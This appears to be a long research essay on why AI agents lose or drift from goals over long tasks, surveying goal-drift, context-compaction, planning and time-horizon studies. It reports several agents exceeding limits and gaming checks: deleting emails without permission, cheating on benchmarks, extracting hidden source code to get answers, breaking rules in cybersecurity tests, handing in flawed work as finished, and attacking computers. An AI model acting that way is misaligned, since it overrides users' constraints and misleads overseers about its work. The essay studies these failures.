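An agent can still learn a good deal by keeping notes. After a year of selling software, it might write that schools buy and hospitals don't, and use that note in every later decision. But it has to recognise the lesson and put it into words. A value function would adjust after every sale and every lost customer, even when the pattern was too faint or complicated for the agent to describe. After months of work, the agent may have excellent notes, but its trained sense of which situations are promising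 won't have changed.

Developers could keep training the agent while it works. If they updated the weights every three months, they would make 40 updates over a ten-year project, but if the only reward depended on the project's outcome, the first 39 updates would have no result to learn from.

The fortieth would not help under GRPO either. GRPO compares an attempt with others at the same task, and the founder has only one company. With no others in the group, the company's reward equals the group average, so every step of the ten years gets a weight of zero whether she sells the company or not. A developer could compare companies run by many copies of the agent, but the companies would differ in their products, customers and luck. A value function can learn from a single company because it compares each day with a forecast, but over ten years errors would accumulate in the long chain of estimates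 behind that forecast.

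## Whether language-model agents keep the goal they are given

A language-model agent's weights stay fixed, so it has to get its goal from text. It keeps the goal only while that text is available and still influences its actions. Experiments have found that either condition can fail.

### Where the goal is stored

Suppose the founder asks an agent to put five years of accounts in order for a buyer's auditors, and tells it not to contact customers. Her request goes into the context window, so it is part of the model's input at every step.

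For longer jobs, developers often store a plan outside the context window as well. Anthropic describes a harness in which one agent breaks a product description into tasks and another carries them out one feature at a time, leaving files for the next session. According to a talk page from AI Engineer (2026), these files include a progress file and a feature list that marks which features pass their tests. The team stored the list as JSON, a format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

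OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also store the goal itself. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that a Goal specifies what should be true at the end, how to check that it is true, and which constraints must hold. The Goal persists while Codex works through many turns.

When the context window is nearly full, the harness may have the model summarise its work so far and then discard the older text, a process called compaction. From then on the model sees only the compacted text, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, so the goal may depend on the summary. The harness in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original request word for word, along with the summary, the latest action and its result. Others replace the whole conversation with the summary, so a rule in the user's first message survives only if the summary repeats it.

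### One long run

Suppose the founder's agent works for 30 days and produces 500,000 tokens a day. Its context window holds a million tokens, and the harness triggers a summary at 900,000, so the agent writes about 16 summaries.

The goal can change during planning, before the work begins. Suppose the agent turns the goal "in order for a buyer's auditors" into 60 checks. If none of them covers unpaid taxes, the company can fail the audit even though the agent completes every check.

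Over the next two days, hundreds of thousands of tokens of invoices, emails and the agent's own actions build up after the founder's request. The request is still in the model's context, but the model may give more weight to its recent actions, or to a sales manager who writes every morning asking for something else.

The agent's first summary then records that it has finished four checks and that twelve invoices need confirming, but leaves out the rule about customers. The obvious next step is now to email twelve customers. The second summary draws on the first, so the rule stays lost unless someone repeats it. Even if each summary had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the rule, the chance that all 16 would keep it is about 19 per cent.

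A harness that keeps the founder's first message avoids this loss. But if she tells the agent on day 12 to leave one supplier's account alone, that instruction lasts only if the summaries include it or if the agent or the harness copies it into a file.

### Drift with the goal in view

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) describe their study as the first comprehensive evaluation of goal drift over long runs. Their agent manages an investment fund. Its instructions give it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it holds, and stay in the context window throughout. In each simulated quarter, the agent receives a budget and growth forecasts, and it can check emissions and trade stocks. The high-emission stocks grow much faster, so the agent can't pursue both profit and low emissions.

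In some runs, the agent receives news articles and emails that contain pressure towards the other goal but no instruction to change. For example, a pension fund complains that the fund's environmental policy is costing retirees money.

The researchers measured drift in two ways:

- Drift through action is the fall in the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.
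- Drift through inaction applies when the agent has to change course. It is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, minus the same share in the comparison run.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. Under 30 quarters of pressure, agents with a plainly worded profit goal had action scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the researchers told the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the alternative, drift fell significantly in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted their instructions. A fund manager whose instructions mention only profit might reasonably think that a polluted water supply matters too.

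In a harder test, the agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 quarters, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens. The longer this phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all its high-emission stocks.

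In one published transcript of partial drift, the agent mentions its low-emission objective, then cites "stakeholder concerns" and decides to put half of its new budget into two oil companies. The purchases fail only because those stocks aren't available that quarter. About 56 per cent of its portfolio is still in high-emission stocks, and it doesn't try to sell them. It then helps a colleague with his data and ends the quarter.

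The longest runs cover 74 quarters, or more than 18 simulated years, but they are weak evidence about whether agents would keep their goal through a ten-year project, because the agent makes only a few decisions per quarter and the whole history fits in its context window. Arike and colleagues point out that an engineering task that takes a human expert an hour can already take a model millions of tokens.

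### Why the agents drifted

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because their instructions were far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents drifted much less in almost every case, so distance alone doesn't explain the original drift.

They then tested whether agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour. They kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced all the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence. Agents drifted more when the context contained more of these replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do worst here too. This fits the idea that a model continues whatever pattern it finds in its context. The researchers call the result suggestive. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and producing gibberish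 after reading a lot of it isn't quite the same failure as continuing to buy oil stocks.

In the final experiment, models continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks after its own profit phase, but it sometimes did after GPT-4o mini's. Most of the differences for individual models were again not significant. Each model's 20 runs continued from a single record of the profit phase, so an unusual record could have affected all of them.

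### Taking over another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested the effect of other agents' records on newer models. They used GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning. They ran each trading experiment ten times and scored drift in each quarter as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

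The score ranges from 0, when the agent holds only the right stocks, to 1, when it holds only the wrong ones. It covers only the current quarter, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to 0.

In the pressure experiment, where the goal was profit, all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then took the record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten quarters. They did the same with records in which GPT-4o-mini had first pursued a temporary emissions goal and should then have switched to profit.

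| Record that the model continued | Newer models that reliably kept or returned to the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| Its own, under pressure for 30 quarters | All |
| GPT-4o-mini's, after 30 quarters of pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| GPT-4o-mini's, with a temporary goal for 16 quarters | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| GPT-4o-mini's, with a temporary goal for 32 quarters | GPT-5.1 |

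After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, Qwen3 and Gemini without extended reasoning generally moved even further from the goal. Claude and Gemini with reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't fully follow it. In the longest test, most of the models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited.

An investor who takes over someone else's portfolio might think that an instruction to use the whole budget applies only to new money. Menon and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the instructions, one of which said explicitly that the budget included existing holdings. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only with the explicit version. The other models changed little, and the results in the table come from the explicit version, so ambiguity accounts for only part of the drift.

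Following the original instructions over a later message turned out to be a different ability from resisting inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the profit goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the original instructions in every run. Qwen3 followed them next most often, although it had readily inherited drift. Gemini usually switched to the user's goal, which is arguably what an agent should do when its user openly changes the task.

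The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a period of pressure, only Qwen3 still drifted notably. Each test used five runs, and ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

Inherited drift matters for long projects because they involve many handovers. A company might use a cheap model for routine work and switch to a better one when something goes wrong, and the better model would then start from the record of that failure. Even an agent that works alone goes through a handover each time it writes a summary and continues from it.

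### Instructions lost in summaries

In the trading experiments, the goal stayed in the context window throughout. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when compaction removes an instruction. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user said so. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it, and the agent then received a message such as "continue".

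The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In one of these, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

The summary dropped the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37 per cent). It deleted emails in only 2 of the 25 sessions (8 per cent) where the summary kept the instruction. The sessions weren't fully independent, because they came from 20 random seeds with five versions of the "continue" message each, but the difference is large.

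When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions in which the agent deleted emails fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because the summaries still described the task as deleting emails. If so, restoring a lost rule doesn't fully correct for a summary that has also changed the goal.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested more capable models on longer jobs. In one job, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The instructions forbid it to copy the original, use the internet or submit something that merely wraps the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for writing summaries asked for constraints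 that should persist.

The average summary left out 2.73 rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 0.51 with Claude Opus 4.6. This difference between models may partly explain the rise over time, because the GPT models may have written most of the late summaries. They averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run when compaction came earliest. The omissions don't explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first summary.

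Constraints from real users were kept more often. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, the next summary kept 81 per cent of the 269 constraints that users had given. It lost 6 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down the information required to continue the work, and that it can continue without a record of what it was told not to do.

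Wang and colleagues report that summaries kept far fewer constraints, 17 per cent on average. They used mostly smaller models and inserted the constraints into long conversations about other things. But when they used constraints from the original coding tasks, no method kept more than 29 per cent, so the artificial conversations can't fully explain the low figure.

A better summary can reduce these losses but can't rule them out. A summary is shorter than the history it replaces, so different histories can produce the same summary (*KVMem*, 2026). For example, "Four checks finished, twelve invoices to confirm" could describe a job in which the agent is allowed to contact customers or one in which it isn't, and the agent can't tell which from the summary alone. To be sure of keeping everything it will need, the agent would have to know in advance which details will matter.

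### Harnesses that protect the goal

The simplest remedy is to store the user's instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages, copies any lasting constraint into a list and adds the list after each summary. The list kept between 90 and 95 per cent of constraints. Compliance, measured by whether the agent chose the right one of two answers, rose from about 54 per cent, barely better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 per cent. A harness that keeps such a list also needs a way to remove rules that the user has withdrawn.

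Saving more text helps less if the agent doesn't read it. In one test, Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. This didn't improve performance on any of their three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

A harness can also select what the agent sees at each decision. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang, Pneg and Wang, 2026) describes a harness that displays each of the task's requirements beside the evidence linked to it. It raised GPT-5.6-luna's average success rate on three sets of tasks from 44.5 to 50.2 per cent, with most of the gain coming from one set of search tasks. DeepSeek-v4-flash's average rose from 43.8 to 45.9 per cent, but it did worse on those search tasks. Agents using four other methods of managing context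 or plans had far lower averages than an ordinary agent. The researchers ran all the comparisons themselves and don't claim that disorganised information caused the original failures. Still, the results give little reason to assume that an elaborate harness is better than a simple one.

Developers also design summaries to prevent particular mistakes. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes summaries that list goals, constraints and unfinished items, and that distinguish what the agent tried from what it has seen happen. For example, an agent may have told a program to export a file without confirming that the file exists.

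Some remedies are needed only for a particular model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the developers added resets that gave it a fresh window. They warn that fixes like this rest on assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which can go out of date as models improve.

An agent can drift from its plan even when the plan is perfectly preserved. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift develops gradually through steps that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after a lot of wasted work. It proposes training a separate agent to watch for drift and correct it as it happens. That agent's role resembles that of the manager in Greenblatt's company, who keeps redirecting an employee with a shorter planning horizon.

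### Whether stored text works as an intention

Bratman argues that an intention settles what an agent will do, leads it to look for ways to do it, and rules out conflicting options. Stored text can serve the first two functions fairly well. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the agents could reread their own files to recover the goal and their progress. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well whether compaction came early or late, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark when compaction came early.

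Stored text is much less reliable at ruling options out. Bratman's traveller never considers the afternoon limousine, but an agent whose summary has lost "don't contact any customers" may well consider emailing them. The agent doesn't believe that the rule has served its purpose or become impossible to follow, which are the only reasons Cohen and Levesque allowed for dropping it.

Critics can fairly say that an agent isn't keeping the goal itself if its harness has to repeat its instructions. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that need different repairs. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from later contexts. In binding drift, the intention is present, but the model fails to connect it with what it concerns. A list of constraints can restore missing text, but it helps less when an agent can state the right goal and still keeps the wrong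 stocks.

Something inside an agent can still protect its goal. In the trading task, GPT-5.1 returned to its assigned goal after every record it inherited, without extra help from a harness, so its weights must contain some tendency to follow the instructions over the example of earlier behaviour. It is unknown whether this resembles the way people's attention shields a goal from temptation. Whether firmer goals would be safe is a separate question.

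Menon and colleagues also ran a small version of the test proposed earlier for goals kept outside the agent, in which a user reverses the goal of a long project. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as people who favour external goals would predict. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with reasoning usually switched.

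The weights of the models that kept pursuing profit hadn't changed, so the old goal could persist only through the 15 quarters of text in the context window. The researchers had also changed the instructions without announcing it, and the emails in the second phase argued for profit. A founder who changes her agent's goal might therefore do better to restart it with the new instruction and a short factual account of the company, leaving out the transcript of its work toward the old goal, though Menon and colleagues didn't test this.

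## What makes current agents fail at long tasks

When researchers repeated a lost instruction after a summary, their email agent broke the instruction less often, but still broke it sometimes. Reminding an agent of its goal at every step can similarly test whether losing the goal is what makes it fail at long tasks. If it still fails, the cause must be something else, perhaps its planning, memory or reliability.

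The test can mislead, because an agent may have the right goal in view and not act on it, as some of the trading agents did. What an agent was doing when it failed therefore also matters, since one that spends thirty steps trying to log in is still working on the task.

### What agents manage now

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long most of the tasks take them. It runs an agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way and is always much shorter.

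Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long they would take a person. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That model's horizon at 80 per cent success was about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

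METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

The agents did worse at tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

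A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs to do it, so it doesn't show how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each project, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

OpenAI's records of its own research are closer to ordinary work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose research priorities and decide which ideas and results are worth pursuing.

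OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), a November follow-up, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

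Naam compares records like these with the benchmark. He estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 times longer than his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his estimate for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work.

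Another recent test, GDPx from the research firm SemiAnalysis, sets realistic tasks in 11 fields and allows up to eight hours per task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and no model completed any of the legal ones. Safety filters lowered some of the scores, so the 12 per cent partly reflects refusals.

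### How far hours are from years

If the founder works 2,000 hours a year, she will work 20,000 hours before selling her company. The table shows how many times today's horizons would have to double to reach that length, and how long that would take at 3.6 months per doubling.

| Starting point | Length now | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks | 40 hours | 9.0 | 2.7 years |
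| Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, 80% success | 4 hours | 12.3 | 3.7 years |
| Agents on real tasks at OpenAI, 80% success (Naam's estimate) | 16 minutes | 16.2 | 4.9 years |

These times are short because exponential growth quickly closes even large gaps. But the calculation assumes that the trend will continue far beyond any task METR has tested. The last row is especially optimistic, since Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

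Counting the founder's hours may also overstate the task's length. METR points out that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. Much of a company's work, including most of its customer emails, can be divided in the same way. Running the company is a long task because some decisions depend on earlier ones, such as six years of decisions that follow from the choice of market. Nobody knows how many of the 20,000 hours go into this dependent work.

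### Failing at the same tasks every time

An agent could fail because at every step it has a small chance of drifting off the task and never returning to it. These chances add up quickly, as the earlier arithmetic on abandonment showed. If this were the main cause, success would depend mostly on a task's length, and an agent would pass nearly every task near its horizon on some attempts and fail it on others.

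By contrast, METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, got the same result on every attempt at about two-thirds of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. If every attempt had an even chance of success, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks.

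So most of these failures seem to be specific to particular tasks. A missing skill or a recurring planning mistake would explain that better than the agent losing its goal at random. Goal loss could still cause some of the failures, because a task might contain something that distracts the agent every time.

The breakdown by kind of work at OpenAI also suggests that losing track of a goal isn't the main reason agents fail. Agents succeeded without help at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring requires an agent to keep track of its goal while little happens, so agents should do badly at it if that were their main difficulty. But monitoring may just be easier work, and the comparison doesn't control for the length of the tasks.

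TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI found weaknesses in agents' research judgement, software quality, experiment planning and ability to produce reliable results. Work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. An agent that hands in such work has pursued its task until it judged the task complete, but has not accurately judged how well it did.

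### Choices that look good and lead nowhere

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model agents fail because they choose each step by how good it looks at the time. They call this a greedy policy. It works on short tasks, but on long ones an attractive early step can leave the agent unable to reach the goal.

They tested this with questions that an agent answers by following links between facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, the agent should go from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Because the question asks about a place, the link to the filming location may look more relevant, but it doesn't lead to the answer. The researchers gave the agent a map of the links that always contained a correct route, so missing information could not explain a failure. They also kept the question the same throughout.

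They compared four ways of choosing a link. The single-step agent takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several partial routes but ranks them by the same kind of score. Lookahead tries out a few steps before choosing. The fourth method, FLARE, is the researchers' remedy. It works as follows:

- A language model proposes a small number of possible actions.
- The program simulates what might follow each one, by default three steps ahead.
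- A language model compares the simulated routes and scores them, and the program passes each score back to the actions that began the route.
- The agent takes only the best next action, then plans again from where it ends up.

The researchers looked for where the agents went wrong by building traps, which were links that scored well at first but led to a bad part of the map.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
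|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovers after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search took the trap more often than the single-step agent did, so considering more routes doesn't help if the agent judges them all by first impressions. The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced every agent to start with the right link, and they all failed when forced to start with the trap. This suggests that the first decision caused almost all of the damage in this setting.

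On the hardest of three sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 59.8 per cent with single steps to 71.8 per cent with FLARE. Planning also made up for a weaker model in five of six comparisons, where a small Llama model with FLARE beat GPT-4o choosing single steps.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose consulting has a higher immediate score than building a product, but it leads to nothing further, while the product leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy agent chooses consulting and gets zero, however large M is.

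The proof is correct but shows less than it seems to, because it allows a score that contains no information about the future. If the score accurately forecast the final result, taking the best-scoring step each time would be the best policy. Sutton wants a value function to provide that forecast. So the proof shows that an agent needs a forecast, and simulating the future before each action is only one way to get it.

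The researchers' own results on household chores in ALFWorld support this reading. An ordinary agent completed 61.3 per cent of the chores, and FLARE raised this to 77.8 per cent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4 per cent without a separate search, apparently because training had put most of the necessary foresight into its weights.

Looking ahead also has a limit, which they quantify in another proof. An agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps can, in the worst case, miss (H − 1)/(k + 1) rewards, rounded down, each as large as any the task offers. With one decision a day for ten years, an agent looking three days ahead could miss 912 rewards, and one looking a year ahead could still miss 9. The founder would need an estimate of what happens after the simulation stops, which the critic in LeCun's design is meant to provide.

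These experiments also involve routes of only a few steps, and the agent can simulate them because it has the map. A founder has no such map of her market. Treating a language model's reasoning as greedy is an assumption, since a model can write out several possible futures before it acts, and recent models reason for much longer than the ones tested here.

FLARE commits only to its task and reconsiders its plan after every step. On the household chores, a similar search that committed to its whole plan succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time, about four percentage points less than FLARE. This supports Singh's rule that an agent should be less committed to its means than to its ends.

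### Reminding the agent at every step

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) come close to running the test directly in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*. One of the methods they compare, ReflAct, makes the agent reflect before every action on how its current situation relates to the goal. The ordinary method, ReAct, has the agent think, act and look at the result. ReAct keeps the instruction in the agent's history but doesn't make the agent return to it.

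Their own method, the Verify-Backtrack Loop (VBL), keeps an explicit stack of goals. The original task always stays at the bottom, and the agent's current goal is at the top. If the founder's agent is preparing the sale, the stack might hold "sell the company", then "get the accounts audited", then "find the missing invoices". A separate step checks whether the top goal still serves the task and whether the agent can carry it out yet. If something has to happen first, the program adds it to the stack as a new goal. The program removes the top goal when the agent has completed it, and returns to the goal below if the top one no longer serves the task. After two failures in a row, another step diagnoses the cause.

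AppWorld's Challenge set, the hardest of the benchmarks used, has 417 everyday tasks that an agent carries out by writing code to operate simulated apps.

| Model | ReAct | ReflAct (reflects on the goal at every step) | VBL (goal stack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 13.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 28.5% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 48.7% | 60.0% |

The reminded agents still failed between half and seven-eighths of the tasks, and two of the three did worse with the reminder than without it, so they failed mainly for reasons other than lacking the goal. Reminders did help elsewhere. Across all the models and benchmarks, ReflAct beat ReAct in nine of twelve comparisons, and with GPT-4o it raised success on household chores from 85.1 to 93.3 per cent.

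One AppWorld task illustrates the other failures. The agent has to settle the cost of a shared dinner by asking its user's roommates for money and paying a friend. The payment app rejects any request made without an access token, which the agent gets by logging in. The ReAct agent discovered this only after an error, then alternated between unauthorised requests, badly formed logins and searches of the documentation until it ran out of steps. It passed one of the task's ten checks. The ReflAct agent kept track of the overall goal but still made unauthorised requests, and it passed four. With VBL, the program added "log in" to the stack after the first error, and the agent passed all ten.

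All of these agents remembered the dinner, but the two that failed didn't turn an error message into a new intermediate goal. Setting such a goal is close to what Bratman means when he says an intention leads people to look for ways to carry it out.

How often VBL used each repair also roughly indicates why agents fail. On the Challenge set, it added a missing prerequisite in 65 to 94 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, and gave up on a goal and went back in 8 to 27 per cent. These figures rely on the model's own diagnosis, which may be wrong, but they suggest that agents more often miss a necessary step than pursue the wrong aim.

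A stack can also do harm if nothing updates its goals correctly. When the researchers removed the diagnosis step and kept the rest, GPT-4o's success rate on the easier AppWorld tasks fell to 39.3 per cent, below the 48.8 per cent it reached with no stack.

The gains were also much smaller for the stronger models. On the Challenge set, VBL raised the small Qwen model's score by 22 points and DeepSeek's by less than 4. With the Qwen model on that set, VBL used about twice as many tokens per attempt as ReAct, so some of the improvement may come from extra thinking. Liu and colleagues did not test the leading models of 2026.

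### A business that falls apart

An AppWorld attempt ends after at most 60 steps. Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation from the company Andon Labs, lasts much longer. An agent runs a vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a full run can use more than 20 million tokens.

Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. An agent might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then fail to recover. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report a crime to the FBI.

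Andon Labs found no clear connection between these collapses and when the context window filled up, so running out of space was probably not the main cause. However, an agent can also overlook information that is still in its context.

The agent that closed its business is the closest example here to a founder who quits too early, but a rule of commitment would not have prevented the closure. Cohen and Levesque's theory lets an agent drop a goal once it believes that success is impossible, and this agent believed that. It needed to check whether the goods had arrived. Because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, the simulation is better evidence of how a long run can fail than of how often current agents fail.

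### Which explanation fits which failure

Some of the confusion about why agents fail at long tasks comes from using "long" to mean several things. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information lasts from one session to the next. An agent with a short context window can complete a thousand-step task if its harness writes good summaries, and a model with a huge window may retain nothing in the next session. They find that the harness, rather than the model, often limits the length of task an agent can complete. How much each contributes to an agent's ability is still an open question.

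The experiments allow a rough sorting by what repaired each failure.

| What goes wrong | What helped | What the agent lacked |
|---|---|---|
| It takes a promising first step that leads nowhere | Simulating and scoring what comes next, or training | A forecast of success |
| It repeats an action that can't work yet | Adding the missing prerequisite as a goal | A way to revise its plan |
| It breaks a rule that a summary left out | Copying the rule into each new context | A record of the instruction |
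| It follows an old pattern with the right goal in view | Using a model that resists the pattern | A firm hold on the goal |
| It hands in flawed work as finished | A person who checks the work | An accurate judgement of its own progress |

The first and last rows best support Sutton's position. Both describe an agent that can't tell how well it is doing, which a good value function would let it do. But in the experiments the missing judgement came from a simulator, earlier training or a person, so these failures show that agents need such a signal, but not that they must produce it themselves while they work. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by criticising it unless they get outside feedback.

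People who think that goals can stay outside the agent can cite the missing prerequisites and the lost rules as evidence, since a program that stores and updates text fixed both problems. But the program depends on the model's judgement. VBL's stack helped only when the model diagnosed failures well enough to update it.

The case for persistent intent inside the agent rests mainly on the row about old patterns, where repeating the goal isn't enough. GDPx may also support it, since models in its alignment tests broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. But this is a failure of memory only if the models lost sight of the rules rather than ignored them. METR (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that revealed a task's expected answer, which looks like steady pursuit of a good score by forbidden means.

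On tasks of a few hours, then, dropped goals seem to cause fewer failures than poor planning and poor judgement. They could still become the main obstacle on tasks of several years. A 0.1 per cent chance of dropping the goal each day would ruin nearly all ten-year plans, as calculated earlier. On one-day tasks, the same chance would cause only one failure in a thousand attempts, which nobody would notice among agents that fail at 65 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks for other reasons. Researchers could detect the problem only with thousands of short runs, or with much longer runs by an agent that had stopped making the other mistakes.

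## Whether skill at long tasks brings goals nobody assigned

An agent that cheats to get a good score is still pursuing a goal, but it may not be the one its user gave it. Suppose the founder's agent can't get five years of accounts in order, so it forges the missing invoices and the auditors pass the accounts. The agent might want to do what she asked but misunderstand what that includes. It might want only the auditors' approval. Or it might want something that will still matter to it after the audit, such as keeping the company going.

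Soares predicted in 2023 that agents good at long tasks would keep pursuing some goal, probably not exactly the one their developers intended. Christiano replied that a user could change such a system's goal by changing the prompt. There is now more evidence to test these predictions, because some agents can work for days without help, and in July 2026 hundreds of them attacked another company's computers.

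### What would count for each side

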